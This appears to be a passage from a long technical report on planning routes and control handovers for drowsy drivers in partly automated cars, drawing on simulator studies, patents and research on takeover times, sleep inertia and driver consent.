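The proof also assumes that the driver of a parked car eventually takes over, which is reasonable if the driver can sleep first. But the route model counts only the travel time of the next road, perhaps 20 seconds, for each unsuccessful attempt to leave the roadside. A tired driver might need a 30-minute nap, so the model greatly understates the delay from an abort. It also ignores the danger of waiting on a hard shoulder.

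### The ten-city test

Wray tested the two-level planner on road data from ten cities, with 100 trials per city. He compared a human driver, a car driving alone, and the two sharing the driving. The table shows the results for six of the cities. The last column gives the percentage of time the car drove itself where it could.

| City | Human, seconds | Car alone, seconds | Shared, seconds | Automated share |
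|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 | Did not arrive | 128 | 13% |
| Boston | 136 | Did not arrive | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 | Did not arrive | 142 | 85% |
| New York | 294 | Did not arrive | 313 | 54% |
| San Francisco | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

The car alone reached the destination in only three of the ten cities, while sharing the driving worked in all ten. This is the main benefit the experiment shows. Wray also says that the car drove itself for large parts of the routes, but the amount varied a lot, and the shared trips in Seattle used no automation.

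Wray describes the shared and human travel times as relatively similar, but in Chicago sharing the driving made the trip 43% longer. He doesn't explain the extra 43 seconds, even though the planner minimises travel time and could have left the driving to the human. He also doesn't report the number of takeovers and aborts per trip, which would matter most for placing handovers.

The trips in these trials lasted less than six minutes and involved no real drivers. The Recorder (2016), a newspaper, reported that the work had been tested in driving simulator experiments. Wray's dissertation describes a simulator with a real car and three large projectors, in which a person who is reading receives a takeover request. But it leaves experiments with people in a full-scale simulator to future work.

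### Fewer minutes or fewer takeovers

Suppose two routes take equally long. One has a single takeover and 8 minutes of manual driving, and the other has three takeovers and 5 minutes of manual driving. A planner that minimizes only manual driving time picks the second route.

If each takeover has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* takeovers is:

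1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, the chance of a failed takeover is 2% on the first route and 5.9% on the second. The second route saves three minutes of manual driving but nearly triples that chance, so a planner that minimizes only manual minutes would choose the worse route by this measure.

Which route is safer also depends on how dangerous manual driving is and what happens when a takeover fails. Suppose one failed takeover in 100 causes a crash and the rest end in a harmless stop. The two extra takeovers then add 0.039 percentage points to the crash risk. To break even, the crash risk in the three minutes of manual driving saved would have to be just as high. That is a rate of one crash in about 130 hours of manual driving, which is extremely high even for a tired driver. If only one failed takeover in 10,000 caused a crash, the break-even rate would be one crash in about 13,000 hours,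 and the second route could easily be safer.

A designer can include this in the weighted sum by adding a charge for each takeover:

cost = total minutes + w × manual minutes + c × takeovers

With w = 5, saving three manual minutes is worth 15 points. The two extra takeovers carry a penalty of 2*c*, so the planner chooses the single takeover if *c* is above 7.5. The designer would therefore have to accept at least seven and a half minutes of extra travel to avoid one takeover.

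The risk depends on where takeovers happen as well as how many there are. If each takeover on a clear, straight road has a 1% chance of failure, three of them carry a total risk of about 3%. A single takeover just before a sharp bend could easily be riskier than all three.

### Learning what the car does well

These calculations assume that the planner knows which roads the car can handle. Manufacturers can set cautious limits before sale, but some of those limits will force unnecessary takeovers. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a machine learn from human responses when it needs help. Their four levels of autonomy differ from the SAE levels:

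- The human performs the action.
- The machine asks for approval before acting.
- The machine acts while a human watches and can override it.
- The machine acts without supervision.

The machine learns how often people approve, refuse or override its actions in each situation. It then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, counting human effort as part of that penalty. To avoid dangerous experiments, it has to ask permission before trying a level that its current limits rule out.

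Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the system knew exactly how the human would respond. Competence therefore depends on both the human and the machine. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the car can't handle a junction, the system's competence there is low, even if the car could drive it well.

In a simulated test of the method, a campus delivery robot initially sought approval for 45.8% of its actions. By its 150th trip over the same route, it performed 87.5% of its actions without supervision and left the rest to a human. It needed about 275 human responses to reach that level.

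They also simulated a car whose lane was blocked, for example by a parked vehicle. The car had to edge into the oncoming lane before it could see whether the way was clear. With fewer than 60 human responses, it had learned the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations. It eventually passed the obstacle without supervision.

For a tired driver, such learning could remove takeovers or move them to better places. If a car learns that it can drive a curved exit road reliably, the driver can take over on the straight road beyond it.

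But a car that learns from overrides can underestimate how much supervision it needs if its supervisor is tired. Suppose the car handles one merge badly in 20% of attempts. An alert supervisor overrides all of these errors, but a drowsy one misses half, so the override rate is only 10%.

The method assumes that people respond consistently and that their responses don't drift over time. Basich and colleagues point out that early mistakes matter less once the responses settle. But fatigue comes back every night, so collecting more data from tired drivers won't correct the bias it causes. The car should leave out responses from periods when the driver was probably drowsy, or learn separate patterns for alert and drowsy drivers.

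### Drivers who change during the trip

Zilberstein notes that human operators learn with practice, make mistakes, and need time to switch tasks. The switching time depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. A planner can account for this by making the probability of a failed takeover depend on the time of night and on what the driver has done since the start of the trip.

Suppose each takeover has a 1% chance of failure up to half past midnight but a 4% chance at half past one. Three early takeovers then carry a total risk of 3%, which is less than the risk of one late takeover. This reverses the earlier ranking, which was based on a 2% risk for every takeover.

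The workload of manual driving could lower the risk by relieving monotony or raise it by tiring the driver. The model therefore needs to account for the driving before each takeover. It also needs data from real drivers to estimate these effects, which may differ from person to person.

Failures on the same trip also tend to have a common cause. Suppose a driver is drowsy on one night in ten and fails 20% of takeovers on those nights, but never fails when alert. The average failure rate is still 2%. Over three takeovers, the chance of at least one failure is:

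0.1 × (1 − 0.8³) = 4.9%

This is slightly less than the 5.9% for independent failures. But one failure shows that the driver is drowsy, so the next takeover has a 20% chance of failing. The planner should then recommend a stop instead of continuing with a plan that assumed 2%.

The car can also look for signs of drowsiness before it needs the driver to take over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, describes a model that plans when a machine should request a supervisor's attention and when it should transfer control. Their example is a robot exploring areas too complex or risky for it to handle alone. In a Level 3 car, an early request for attention would give the driver time to look around and the planner time to change the route if the driver doesn't respond.

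### Projects and patents

ADAS&ME, an EU-funded project with 31 partners, aimed to combine automated driving with measurements of the driver's condition. *Taking control of the wheel for stressed and exhausted drivers*, an article from the EU's research results service, CORDIS, describes plans for a car that would let a fatigued driver rest, then return control in special situations such as roadworks. The project also planned an emergency manoeuvre for drivers who don't react. Motorcyclists would get warnings that a break was due, with information about nearby rest areas.

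The article gives no test results for any of these. Roadworks are also one of the harder cases for a tired driver, because they combine a takeover with narrow lanes and changed markings. If the roadworks are known in advance, the planner can schedule the takeover well before them or route around them.

An IBM patent application comes closer to planning a route around takeovers. Andres, Lynar and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-autonomous Vehicle Driving System, And Method Of Operating Semi-autonomous Vehicle*, propose forecasting the risks along each possible route and finding the latest moment when the driver must be in control. The car then works backwards:

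alert time = latest moment for the driver to be in control − time the driver needs to take over

If the driver must be in control by 1:29 and needs 40 seconds, the alert comes at 1:28:20. The system can estimate the time needed from a camera that monitors the driver's awareness. It can also use the driver's past responses to events such as an accident scene or a motorway exit, including any recorded before the trip. However, a response recorded in the afternoon, when the driver was rested, would be a poor guide to how quickly the same driver would respond when tired at 1:30 in the morning.

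One claim in the application covers choosing the route with the "lowest driver involvement time". If that time excludes preparing for each takeover, this would repeat the mistake of counting only manual minutes. If each takeover adds *t* minutes, the two routes in the earlier example total 8 + *t* and 5 + 3*t* minutes. The planner picks the route with one takeover only if *t* is above 1.5 minutes. With the 40 seconds from the example, it would still pick the route with three.

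If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops safely by itself. The claims contain no test results, and a patent application doesn't need any.

An Atlas Robotics patent filing, with Seo as inventor, adds a check that an operator is available before the car gives up control. The operator may be in the car or at a remote station. A rested remote operator could solve the midnight driver's problem if the connection on an unlit country road were good enough.

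### Choosing the takeover point

The road just after a takeover should be easy to drive. Zilberstein cites driving research in which drivers who hadn't looked across a curve five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. He also warns against takeovers in fairly dense traffic and near hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing that comes into view suddenly. A straight road with little traffic and a clear view gives the driver time to work out what is happening before having to act.

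The planner can calculate the latest position for a takeover request by working backwards from the first difficult point. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a bend. The driver needs 40 seconds to take over (an invented figure) and should have eight seconds to look ahead:

27.8 × (40 + 8) = about 1,330 metres

If the driver still hasn't taken over after 40 seconds, the car is about 220 metres from the bend. It needs 193 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate used earlier, so it can stop before the bend if there is a usable shoulder. The request has to come earlier if the car is travelling faster, the road is wet, or there is a long tunnel or a bridge without a shoulder just before the bend.

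A hard shoulder is a last resort and a poor place to sleep, so the planner should also look for a service area before the takeover point and check the driver's condition before the car passes it. If the last service area is 12 kilometres before the exit, a car travelling at 100 km/h passes it about seven minutes before the exit. A drowsiness check five minutes before the exit would be too late, because the car would already have passed the service area. If the car instead requests a response ten minutes before the exit, it has almost three minutes to prepare to turn off. At Level 3, that time must also cover a takeover unless the car can drive the slip road itself. A service area that the car can enter by itself is therefore much more useful to a sleepy driver than one that requires a takeover.

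## Getting the driver's agreement to a changed route

On the midnight journey, a planner may calculate that stopping for a nap at the last service area, or taking the exit with only five kilometres of country road, is better than following the usual route home, but the driver may still want the usual route. This disagreement can arise in any car with navigation, because changing the route doesn't require the car to steer. If the person is steering, the planner can only give directions, which the driver can ignore. A Level 3 car can take the other exit by itself, so it matters more who has the final say.

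### Four degrees of authority

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a ten-step scale for sharing a decision between a person and a computer. At step 1 the person does everything, and at step 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes a version for ships. Four degrees on this scale matter for a route:

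| Degree | Step | If the driver doesn't answer | What a tired driver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 4 | The route stays the same | One named place, with no searching through menus |
| Ask for approval | 5 | The route stays the same | A yes-or-no question, early enough to repeat |
| Change unless refused | 6 | The route changes | Plenty of time and an easy way to refuse |
| Change without asking | 7 to 10 | The route has already changed | A clear notice and a way to undo the change |

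At steps 2 and 3, the computer lists several options. A sleepy person driving at 110 km/h should not have to compare four routes, so a route planner should narrow the choice to one or two.

The TomTom system that Oymagil describes suggests a stop. If a driver regularly tires after three hours, the system also learns to encourage a break then, before the driver is too tired to think about it.

In a Hyundai AutoEver patent application, the system asks the driver to approve a recommended stop and adds it to the final route only if the driver accepts. According to Prosecution Insights' *Stopover Recommendation Method Based on Fatigue Status and Navigation System*, the US examiner initially rejected several claims as obvious, partly because an earlier application had already described a system that worked this way.

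Toyota's version, proposed in *Systems and Methods for Advanced Resting Time Suggestion* (Ochiai, Nagata and Sasaki, 2017), goes further and uses two tiredness thresholds. When the driver reaches the first, the car picks one of the driver's preferred stops that it can get to before the driver reaches the second, and automatically gives directions to it.

If the driver doesn't respond, the route stays the same at step 5, which requires approval, but changes at step 6. Drowsy drivers are more likely to miss a question, so requiring approval fails most often for those who most need the stop. Changing the route by default avoids this problem, but a driver who missed the notice may first learn of the change when told to take the next exit, and may brake or change lanes too late. The driver therefore needs a second notice well before the turn.

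In the lane-change experiment by Muslim and colleagues, drivers complained about having only six seconds to refuse. A route planner can give drivers more time by prompting them several minutes before the turn.

### Whether sleepy drivers know it

The case for overruling a driver depends partly on how well drivers judge their own condition. *I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am* (Cai, Manousakis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that drivers are aware of sleepiness. High self-ratings of sleepiness predicted crashes and lane deviations, though less strongly on real roads than in simulators.

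In *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023), 16 shift workers drove a real car around a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night's work. The drivers rated their sleepiness and symptoms every 15 minutes. No emergency braking occurred without noticeable symptoms beforehand. Almost all the ratings helped predict an emergency in the next 15 minutes, with odds ratios between 1.76 and 2.4.

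The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (2023) found that drivers often underestimate how drowsy they are. Ninety people started a 150-mile drive in a simulator at 11 p.m. or 2:30 a.m., after a day without naps or caffeine. When they rated their drowsiness as low, 75% of them were moderately or highly drowsy, according to a camera that measured eye closure. Even when their eyes had been closed for more than a quarter of a one-minute interval, they rated their drowsiness as low 25% of the time.

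These results can be reconciled, because drivers can notice heavy eyelids and still underestimate how serious they are. The 75% figure also comes from an experiment designed to make people drowsy, so many participants would have been drowsy whatever they reported. The same low rating is more trustworthy when it comes from a rested driver at noon.

Self-ratings also miss some causes of fatigue. In *Extended Driving Impairs Nocturnal Driving Performances*, drivers felt equally sleepy before the last hour of short, intermediate and long night drives, so their ratings didn't reflect the extra hours of driving. *Driving fatigue increases after the Spring transition to Daylight Saving Time*, a pilot study of young men, found more driving fatigue after the clock change but no significant difference in how sleepy or fatigued the men felt.

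A planner has to time its request carefully. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports three small studies in which people rated themselves 1.2 to 1.5 points sleepier on the KSS after supervising a self-driving car than after driving by hand. A driver who feels fine while steering may feel sleepy after an hour of Level 2 driving.

How sleepy a driver usually is matters less here than how sleepy they are now. In *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, self-ratings on the Epworth scale failed to predict accidents, but that scale covers usual sleepiness, so the result doesn't show that drivers misjudge how they feel at the moment. *Sleep deficiency and motor vehicle crash risk in the general population* found a higher crash risk among people who habitually sleep less than seven hours, even if they don't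 report excessive sleepiness. "How long did you sleep?" is therefore a useful question alongside "Are you sleepy?"

### Why they keep driving

Drivers often keep going even when they know they are drowsy. The AAA Foundation's simulated road had a rest area about every 20 miles, where drivers could nap in a private room, drink coffee or walk around. About half the drivers never stopped, 39% stopped once and 11% stopped twice. The drive had about seven rest areas, so they used fewer than one in ten. Even when they rated themselves as extremely drowsy, they drove past more than 75% of the time.

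The researchers had given the drivers a reason to hurry. Drivers expected $50, plus a dollar for each minute under three hours, up to another $50, but they expected to lose everything if they crashed or left the road. A 20-minute nap could therefore cost them $20. Real drivers face a similar trade-off, but they risk death and may have stronger reasons both to stop and to get home.

Only about 40% of the drivers who took breaks gave sleepiness as the reason. Drivers may therefore be more likely to accept a stop that also has a toilet or a charger. This gives some support to Toyota's use of preferred stops, if they are close enough.

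*Predicting Drowsy Driver Break Taking During Long Drives* (Gaspar, Tefft and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this research, reports that severe lane departures also predicted breaks. Perhaps being frightened persuades some drivers to stop, but a planner should offer the changed route before a severe lane departure happens.

Standard drowsiness warnings don't seem to change the decision much. In NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (2023), a summary from the US road safety agency, 72 men aged 21 to 30 began a 220-mile simulated drive at 2 a.m., after at least 18 hours awake. The driver on the midnight journey has been awake for just as long when setting off. Researchers divided the men into three equal groups:

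| Warning | Lane departures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0 |
| Lane departure warning | 6.9 |
| Lane departure and drowsiness warnings | 6.2 |

The drowsiness warning showed a coffee cup, made a sound and prompted the driver to consider a break. Neither warning led drivers to take more frequent, earlier or longer breaks. The full report, *In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), adds that few drivers considered the notification when deciding whether to stop.

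Compared with no warning, the p-value for the reduction in lane departures was 0.049 with the combined drowsiness and lane warning and 0.061 with the lane warning alone. NHTSA concludes that only the combined warning reduced lane departures, but that makes too much of a small difference on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold. Drivers in the combined group did have their eyes closed less before lane departures, so the drowsiness warning may still have helped.

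With 24 men in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect on breaks. It tested only a general prompt. Drivers might be more likely to take a break if the message named a service area eight minutes away and let them add it to the route by pressing a button.

### How sleep loss affects the choice

Sleep loss can also affect how a person weighs the options. *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that sleep loss harms decisions involving surprises or a change of plan more than it harms familiar, rule-based reasoning. A driver who plans to go home the usual way has to revise that plan to accept a detour.

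*Feedback Blunting* (Whitney et al., 2015) tested this kind of revision directly. Participants learned which stimuli to respond to, and then the rule reversed without warning. People who had been awake for about 62 hours adapted much worse than rested people. The midnight driver has been awake for less than a third as long, so the effect on that driver is probably much smaller.

*Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (Venkatraman et al., 2011) found that one sleepless night shifted people's gambling choices from limiting losses towards increasing gains. If the same applies to driving, a tired driver may give too much weight to getting home half an hour sooner and too little to the small chance of a crash. But choosing between gambles in a laboratory is very different from choosing a route while driving.

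### Whose judgement should count

Some argue that a tired driver's refusal deserves less weight because fatigue impairs the judgement behind it. The AAA Foundation's results support this, since most drivers who rated themselves extremely drowsy kept driving. A crash may also kill other people, who never agreed to the risk.

Comparing a sleepy driver to a drunk one goes too far, though. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, the sleepiness ratings of 30 sleep-deprived people correlated strongly with how badly they drove. The paper contrasts this with alcohol, which can make drivers more confident. A sleepy driver's answer is less reliable than a rested one's, but it is still informative.

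The other side points out that the car may be wrong. False alarms are common even with a fairly good detector, and an estimate may rest on doubtful assumptions. Ochiai and colleagues, for example, suggest that a driver may tire faster in sunny weather than at night. The driver may also have reasons to refuse that no sensor can detect. The service area may feel unsafe, a passenger may be about to take the wheel, or a child at home may be ill.

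A driver who refuses a changed route may be disputing the fatigue estimate ("I'm not tired") or the proposed stop ("I don't want to stop there"). The car may have better evidence than the driver about fatigue, but the driver usually knows more about where to stop. If the driver objects to the stop, the car can offer another place or another exit. A single "no" button doesn't distinguish between the two objections.

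If the system ignores a refusal, the driver may also switch off the planner after one unwanted detour, and it then can't help on any later night. Reagan and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies—Are They Used?*, checked cars at dealership service centres and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them, but lane maintenance systems in only 51%. The study didn't involve route changes, but it shows that drivers don't leave every safety system on.

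Overruling a refusal achieves little when the driver is steering. The planner could withhold directions home, but the driver might then look for them on a phone, which is worse. It makes more sense to accept the refusal, keep giving directions and offer the next suitable stop. In a Level 3 car, the case for changing the route by default is stronger if the driver would otherwise have to take over while very drowsy, but the driver still needs a way to cancel the change.

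### Asking while the driver is alert

The driver could instead set a rule in advance. At noon, for example, the driver might tell the car, "After 11 p.m., if I'm probably too sleepy for the last part of the trip, add a stop of up to 30 minutes." The car then follows a choice the driver made when better able to decide. Philosophers and psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

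On the midnight journey, the driver would already be tired when a consent screen appeared at engine start. The planner therefore has to collect the rule at another time, perhaps when the owner first sets up the navigation.

The rule may not cover later changes in circumstances. Suppose the driver agreed to detours of up to 40 minutes that use more autonomy-capable road. If rain then makes the Level 3 system unavailable, such a detour would follow the rule but defeat its purpose by adding up to 40 minutes of manual driving. If the planner stores the purpose with the rule ("less manual driving when I'm tired"), it can check whether the detour still helps.

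Other changes are harder to detect. A driver who agreed to a nap in June may have a sick child at home in November, and so a good reason to skip it. Treating the old agreement as final would ignore that reason, but letting the driver cancel with a single tap would leave the decision to a tired person again.

One compromise is to let the driver cancel the stop after choosing between "I'm not tired" and "Something has changed". The first answer could prompt the car to offer a shorter stop, and the second could remove the stop immediately. A determined driver can give a false answer, so this only adds a moment's thought. The rule should also expire after a few months, because a driver who has forgotten it is hardly agreeing to it.

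### What to tell the driver

A message about a detour should give the reason, the added minutes and when the driver will next need to take over, so that the driver can be ready. Knowing the reason also lets the driver correct a mistake, such as a wrong wake-up time.

Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested different explanations on 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers were told what the car was doing, why, both or neither. They preferred the reason alone. A description of the action alone led to worse driving, while both together led to the safest driving but more negative feelings. "Rerouting" by itself is therefore a poor message, because it describes the action without the reason. Drivers may have more patience for hearing both about a route change, which is less urgent than sudden braking.

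A convincing explanation can also make people follow a bad route. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin et al., 2017) analysed 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices. The reports show that people sometimes follow directions despite visible danger, although news coverage favours dramatic cases and can't show how common such incidents are. A sleepy driver is probably less likely to question a narrow or flooded road. Before sending a tired person down an unfamiliar road to save 15 kilometres, the planner should check its surface, width and closures, and mention anything it can't confirm.

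Suppose a Level 3 car is driving on the motorway at 1:10 a.m. It might say, "You may be too sleepy for the country road. You have been awake for 19 hours, and your eyes are closing more often. You could nap for 30 minutes at the service area 13 minutes ahead. You would take over on its slip road and be home at 2:20 instead of 1:47. Should I add the stop?" The driver answers, "No, my sister is waiting up for me." The car replies, "Another exit would leave you 5 kilometres of country road instead of 20. You would take over at 1:58 and be home at 2:02. Should I use that exit?" The driver says yes, and the car confirms, "I have changed the route. You can cancel until 1:28."

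The driver rejected the stop without disputing the estimate, so the car offered another remedy instead of arguing. The first announcement takes about 20 seconds, which is acceptable while the car is driving but long for someone who is steering. A driver who is steering could instead hear "You seem sleepy. Stop at the service area in 13 minutes? Home 33 minutes later," and ask for the reason if necessary. The second offer would be bad in a Level 2 car because the driver would have to watch the road for 48 minutes before reaching the country road, instead of 20 on the usual route.

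### When agreement becomes a formality

A high approval rate doesn't show whether drivers agree. They may accept nearly every stop because the suggestions are good, or because pressing "yes" is the quickest way to end the noise. In the NHTSA experiment, the drowsiness alert continued until the driver pressed a button, whether or not the driver stopped to rest, so pressing it showed only that the driver had cleared the alert.

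A designer can look for several warning signs in the car's records and in short interviews after a trip:

- Drivers answer before they could have heard or read the added minutes.
- They accept a 40-minute detour as readily as a five-minute one.
- They can't tell an interviewer why the route changed or where they had to take over.
- Refusing takes more steps than accepting, or the same question returns until the driver says yes.
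- Many drivers cancel the change soon after approving it.

A simulator test can offer drivers a deliberately bad route, such as a detour that adds 40 minutes to save one minute of manual driving. If tired drivers approve it as often as a sensible one, their approval can't serve as a check on the planner's mistakes.

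## Returning the driving to a tired person

The driver has to take over when the automated stretch ends, whichever exit they agree to. Drowsy people seem to grasp the wheel almost as quickly as alert ones, but they may need much longer to understand the traffic around them. People who have just woken up are slower and make more driving errors.

A Level 3 car keeps driving for a while after a takeover request, but a Level 2 car may warn the driver very late or not at all. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their automatic steering couldn't handle. One car left its lane an average of 0.56 seconds after the warning, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds after it. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time. A drowsy driver who waits for such a warning will almost certainly react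 too late.

### From the signal to steady control

A Level 3 takeover begins with a sound, a message or a vibration. The driver looks at the road, puts both hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals, then has to work out how fast the car is going and what the surrounding traffic is doing. After the first deliberate steering or pedal input, the car's speed and lane position may take a while to settle. The steps overlap, and people often switch off the automation before checking a mirror.

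Takeover times are hard to compare because researchers measure them to different endpoints. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured up to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. They cite a collection of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers are fairly quick and a few take much longer, so a warning based on the average is too short for the slow ones.

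After pressing the button that ends automated driving, a person may take several seconds to start controlling the car. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, recorded 540 takeovers by 30 people who had been watching videos in a simulator. The participants took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to steer, brake or accelerate. At 80 km/h, a car travels 86 metres in 3.89 seconds. When the car in front braked hard, the delay after pressing the button fell to 2.73 seconds, while the time to press it hardly changed.

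A gap without driver input isn't always dangerous, since a car on a straight road may need no correction for a few seconds. But the longest gap lasted 21.2 seconds, during which the car travelled 471 metres. These drivers weren't selected for tiredness. If a drowsy driver presses the button and then does nothing, the car shouldn't treat the takeover as complete.

### Drowsy drivers

*Tiredness and level 3*, from the accident research department of the German insurers' association (UDV), reports a simulator experiment with 60 people. Half had slept just under five hours the night before and drove in the evening. The other half had slept almost eight hours and drove during the day. In each half, 15 people drove manually and 15 had a Level 3 system that drove at up to 120 km/h. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) later published the research in a journal as *Asleep at the automated wheel*.

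Trained observers watched the drivers' faces on camera. When drivers who were short of sleep looked moderately tired, with eye closures of half a second to a second, the observers triggered the takeover request. Rested drivers received the request after about an hour. In the scenario, heavy rain disturbed the car's sensors, and five seconds after the request the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h.

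The table shows when about 90% of the drivers with automation had completed each step. The distances follow from the speed.

| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | 1 second | 33 metres |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Switch off the automation | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

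UDV takes the last two glances as a sign that the driver understands the situation. Drivers taking over from automation made these glances up to six seconds later than manual drivers who heard a similar warning. Because both groups included tired people, this delay mainly reflects the effect of automation. The experiment had no group of alert people taking over after a short, undistracted automated drive, so it can't show how much of the delay came from tiredness. Glances are also a rough measure of understanding, since a driver can look at a speedometer without taking in the number.

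After taking over, the drivers with automation coped with the braking car about as well as the manual drivers did. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a tired person drives as well after a takeover as an alert one, because half of the manual drivers were also short of sleep.

In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues tested 31 Audi employees on a real motorway in daylight. Each participant sat on the left of a right-hand-drive Audi, behind a dummy steering wheel and dummy pedals, while an investigator hidden by a curtain drove the car from the right. Two observers in the back seat rated drowsiness on a six-step scale. At the highest step, people closed their eyes for at least four seconds or fell asleep.

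When prompted, participants had to steer the dummy wheel as if changing lanes to avoid a traffic jam, shown as brake lights on three small screens. Nine people did this when alert, when drowsy and when extremely drowsy. Their hands reached the wheel after an average of 1.74 seconds when they were alert and 1.49 seconds at each level of drowsiness. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine people is a very small sample, but if drowsiness had added a whole second, the results would probably have shown it.

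Participants had practised the response twice before reaching the motorway, which may have made it more automatic. A second group, which received its first motorway request only when drowsy, responded about as fast, so Weinbeer and colleagues found no sign that one more request made a difference. They couldn't assess how well a drowsy person would have driven, because the dummy wheel didn't steer the car.

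### Drivers woken from sleep

Sleep inertia is the impaired performance that follows waking. It can affect drivers who doze off at Level 3 without permission, as well as those allowed to sleep at Level 4.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to sleep in a driving simulator on three evenings, after an average of about four hours' sleep the night before. The seat reclined to 45 degrees when the automation came on. After 20, 40 or 60 minutes, the seat moved upright and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. If the driver hadn't pressed the button on the wheel by then, the car stopped.

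Electrodes on the scalp showed that the request woke people from sleep 47 times: 10 times from N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 34 times from the deeper stage N2, and three times from N3, the deepest. In 20 other drives, people did not fall asleep or woke by themselves. Although the takeover was easy, on a straight road without traffic, it took an average of 16.4 seconds in the experiment, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. Two standard deviations above the average is 29.2 seconds, close to the 30 seconds allowed.

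Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) analysed the driving in the same experiment in *Strategic naps in automated driving*. People made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake. But takeover times increased most clearly after N1, and the increase after N2 and N3 was not significant, so the slowest takeovers weren't necessarily the ones that had the most errors.

Sleep depth predicted people's impairment after a nap better than the nap's length did, so a 20-minute timer can't guarantee that the driver wakes from light sleep. People also did worse for a period before the benefits of napping appeared, so a nap that ends at the motorway exit could make the first part of the country road more dangerous.

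Drivers who have just woken can have a raised heart rate while their brains still show signs of sleep. In the first 30 seconds of manual driving, drivers woken from N2 or N3 sleep had heart rates about 9.5 beats per minute higher than drivers who had already been awake. Their brain activity also contained more of the slow waves typical of sleep. People with higher heart rates tended to report more sleepiness. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act at once raises the heart rate. A driver monitor that relies on heart rate could therefore wrongly classify a stressed, sleepy driver as fit to drive.

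Between 30 and 60 seconds after the takeover, the measured differences were no longer statistically significant. Drivers may still have needed more than a minute to recover, because the average heart rate stayed higher for the first four minutes and these readings don't measure driving. Everyone in the comparison was short of sleep, so the differences show what waking adds to existing tiredness. A comparison with rested drivers might have shown a larger gap.

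Earlier experiments had similar results. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, also confirmed sleep with brain recordings, and found that drivers made errors when taking over and drove less well manually afterwards. According to *Resync* (2021), which summarises two of Wörle's studies, sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds. Sixty seconds should be enough to take over after sleep, but drivers who had 15 seconds drove significantly worse.

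### Why a prompt takeover can be a poor one

The motorway experiment found no slowing even in extremely drowsy people, while the sleep experiments found slow reactions and poor driving. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Reaching for the wheel after a loud signal is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. Deciding whether there is room to change lanes takes much more thought, and researchers miss that decision if they stop measuring when the hands touch the wheel.

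Weinbeer and colleagues mention an earlier simulator study in which drowsiness had no effect on how soon drivers intervened but did affect the car's sideways acceleration, which depends on how sharply the driver steers. A planner that recorded only response time would have counted these takeovers as normal.

Being drowsy also differs from having just woken up. Tomzig and colleagues cite research in which sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, slowed responses more than it reduced accuracy, while sleep deprivation mainly reduced accuracy. This suggests that the midnight driver who stays awake may respond promptly at the exit but then steer badly. If the driver dozes off on the way, the response may also be late.

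The difficulty of the situation also matters. Even a tired driver may brake in time for a slowing car straight ahead, because the response is familiar, but an unlit bend with oncoming traffic requires more judgement. Fatigue therefore seems not to impair the first look or the hand movements, at least in people who are still awake. It probably harms judgement and steady steering more, although none of these experiments followed one tired driver through every step on a difficult road.

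### How long the warning should be

Drivers react quickly to a short warning partly because they have no choice. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which people reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. A designer who tries to minimise reaction time could easily choose too short a warning.

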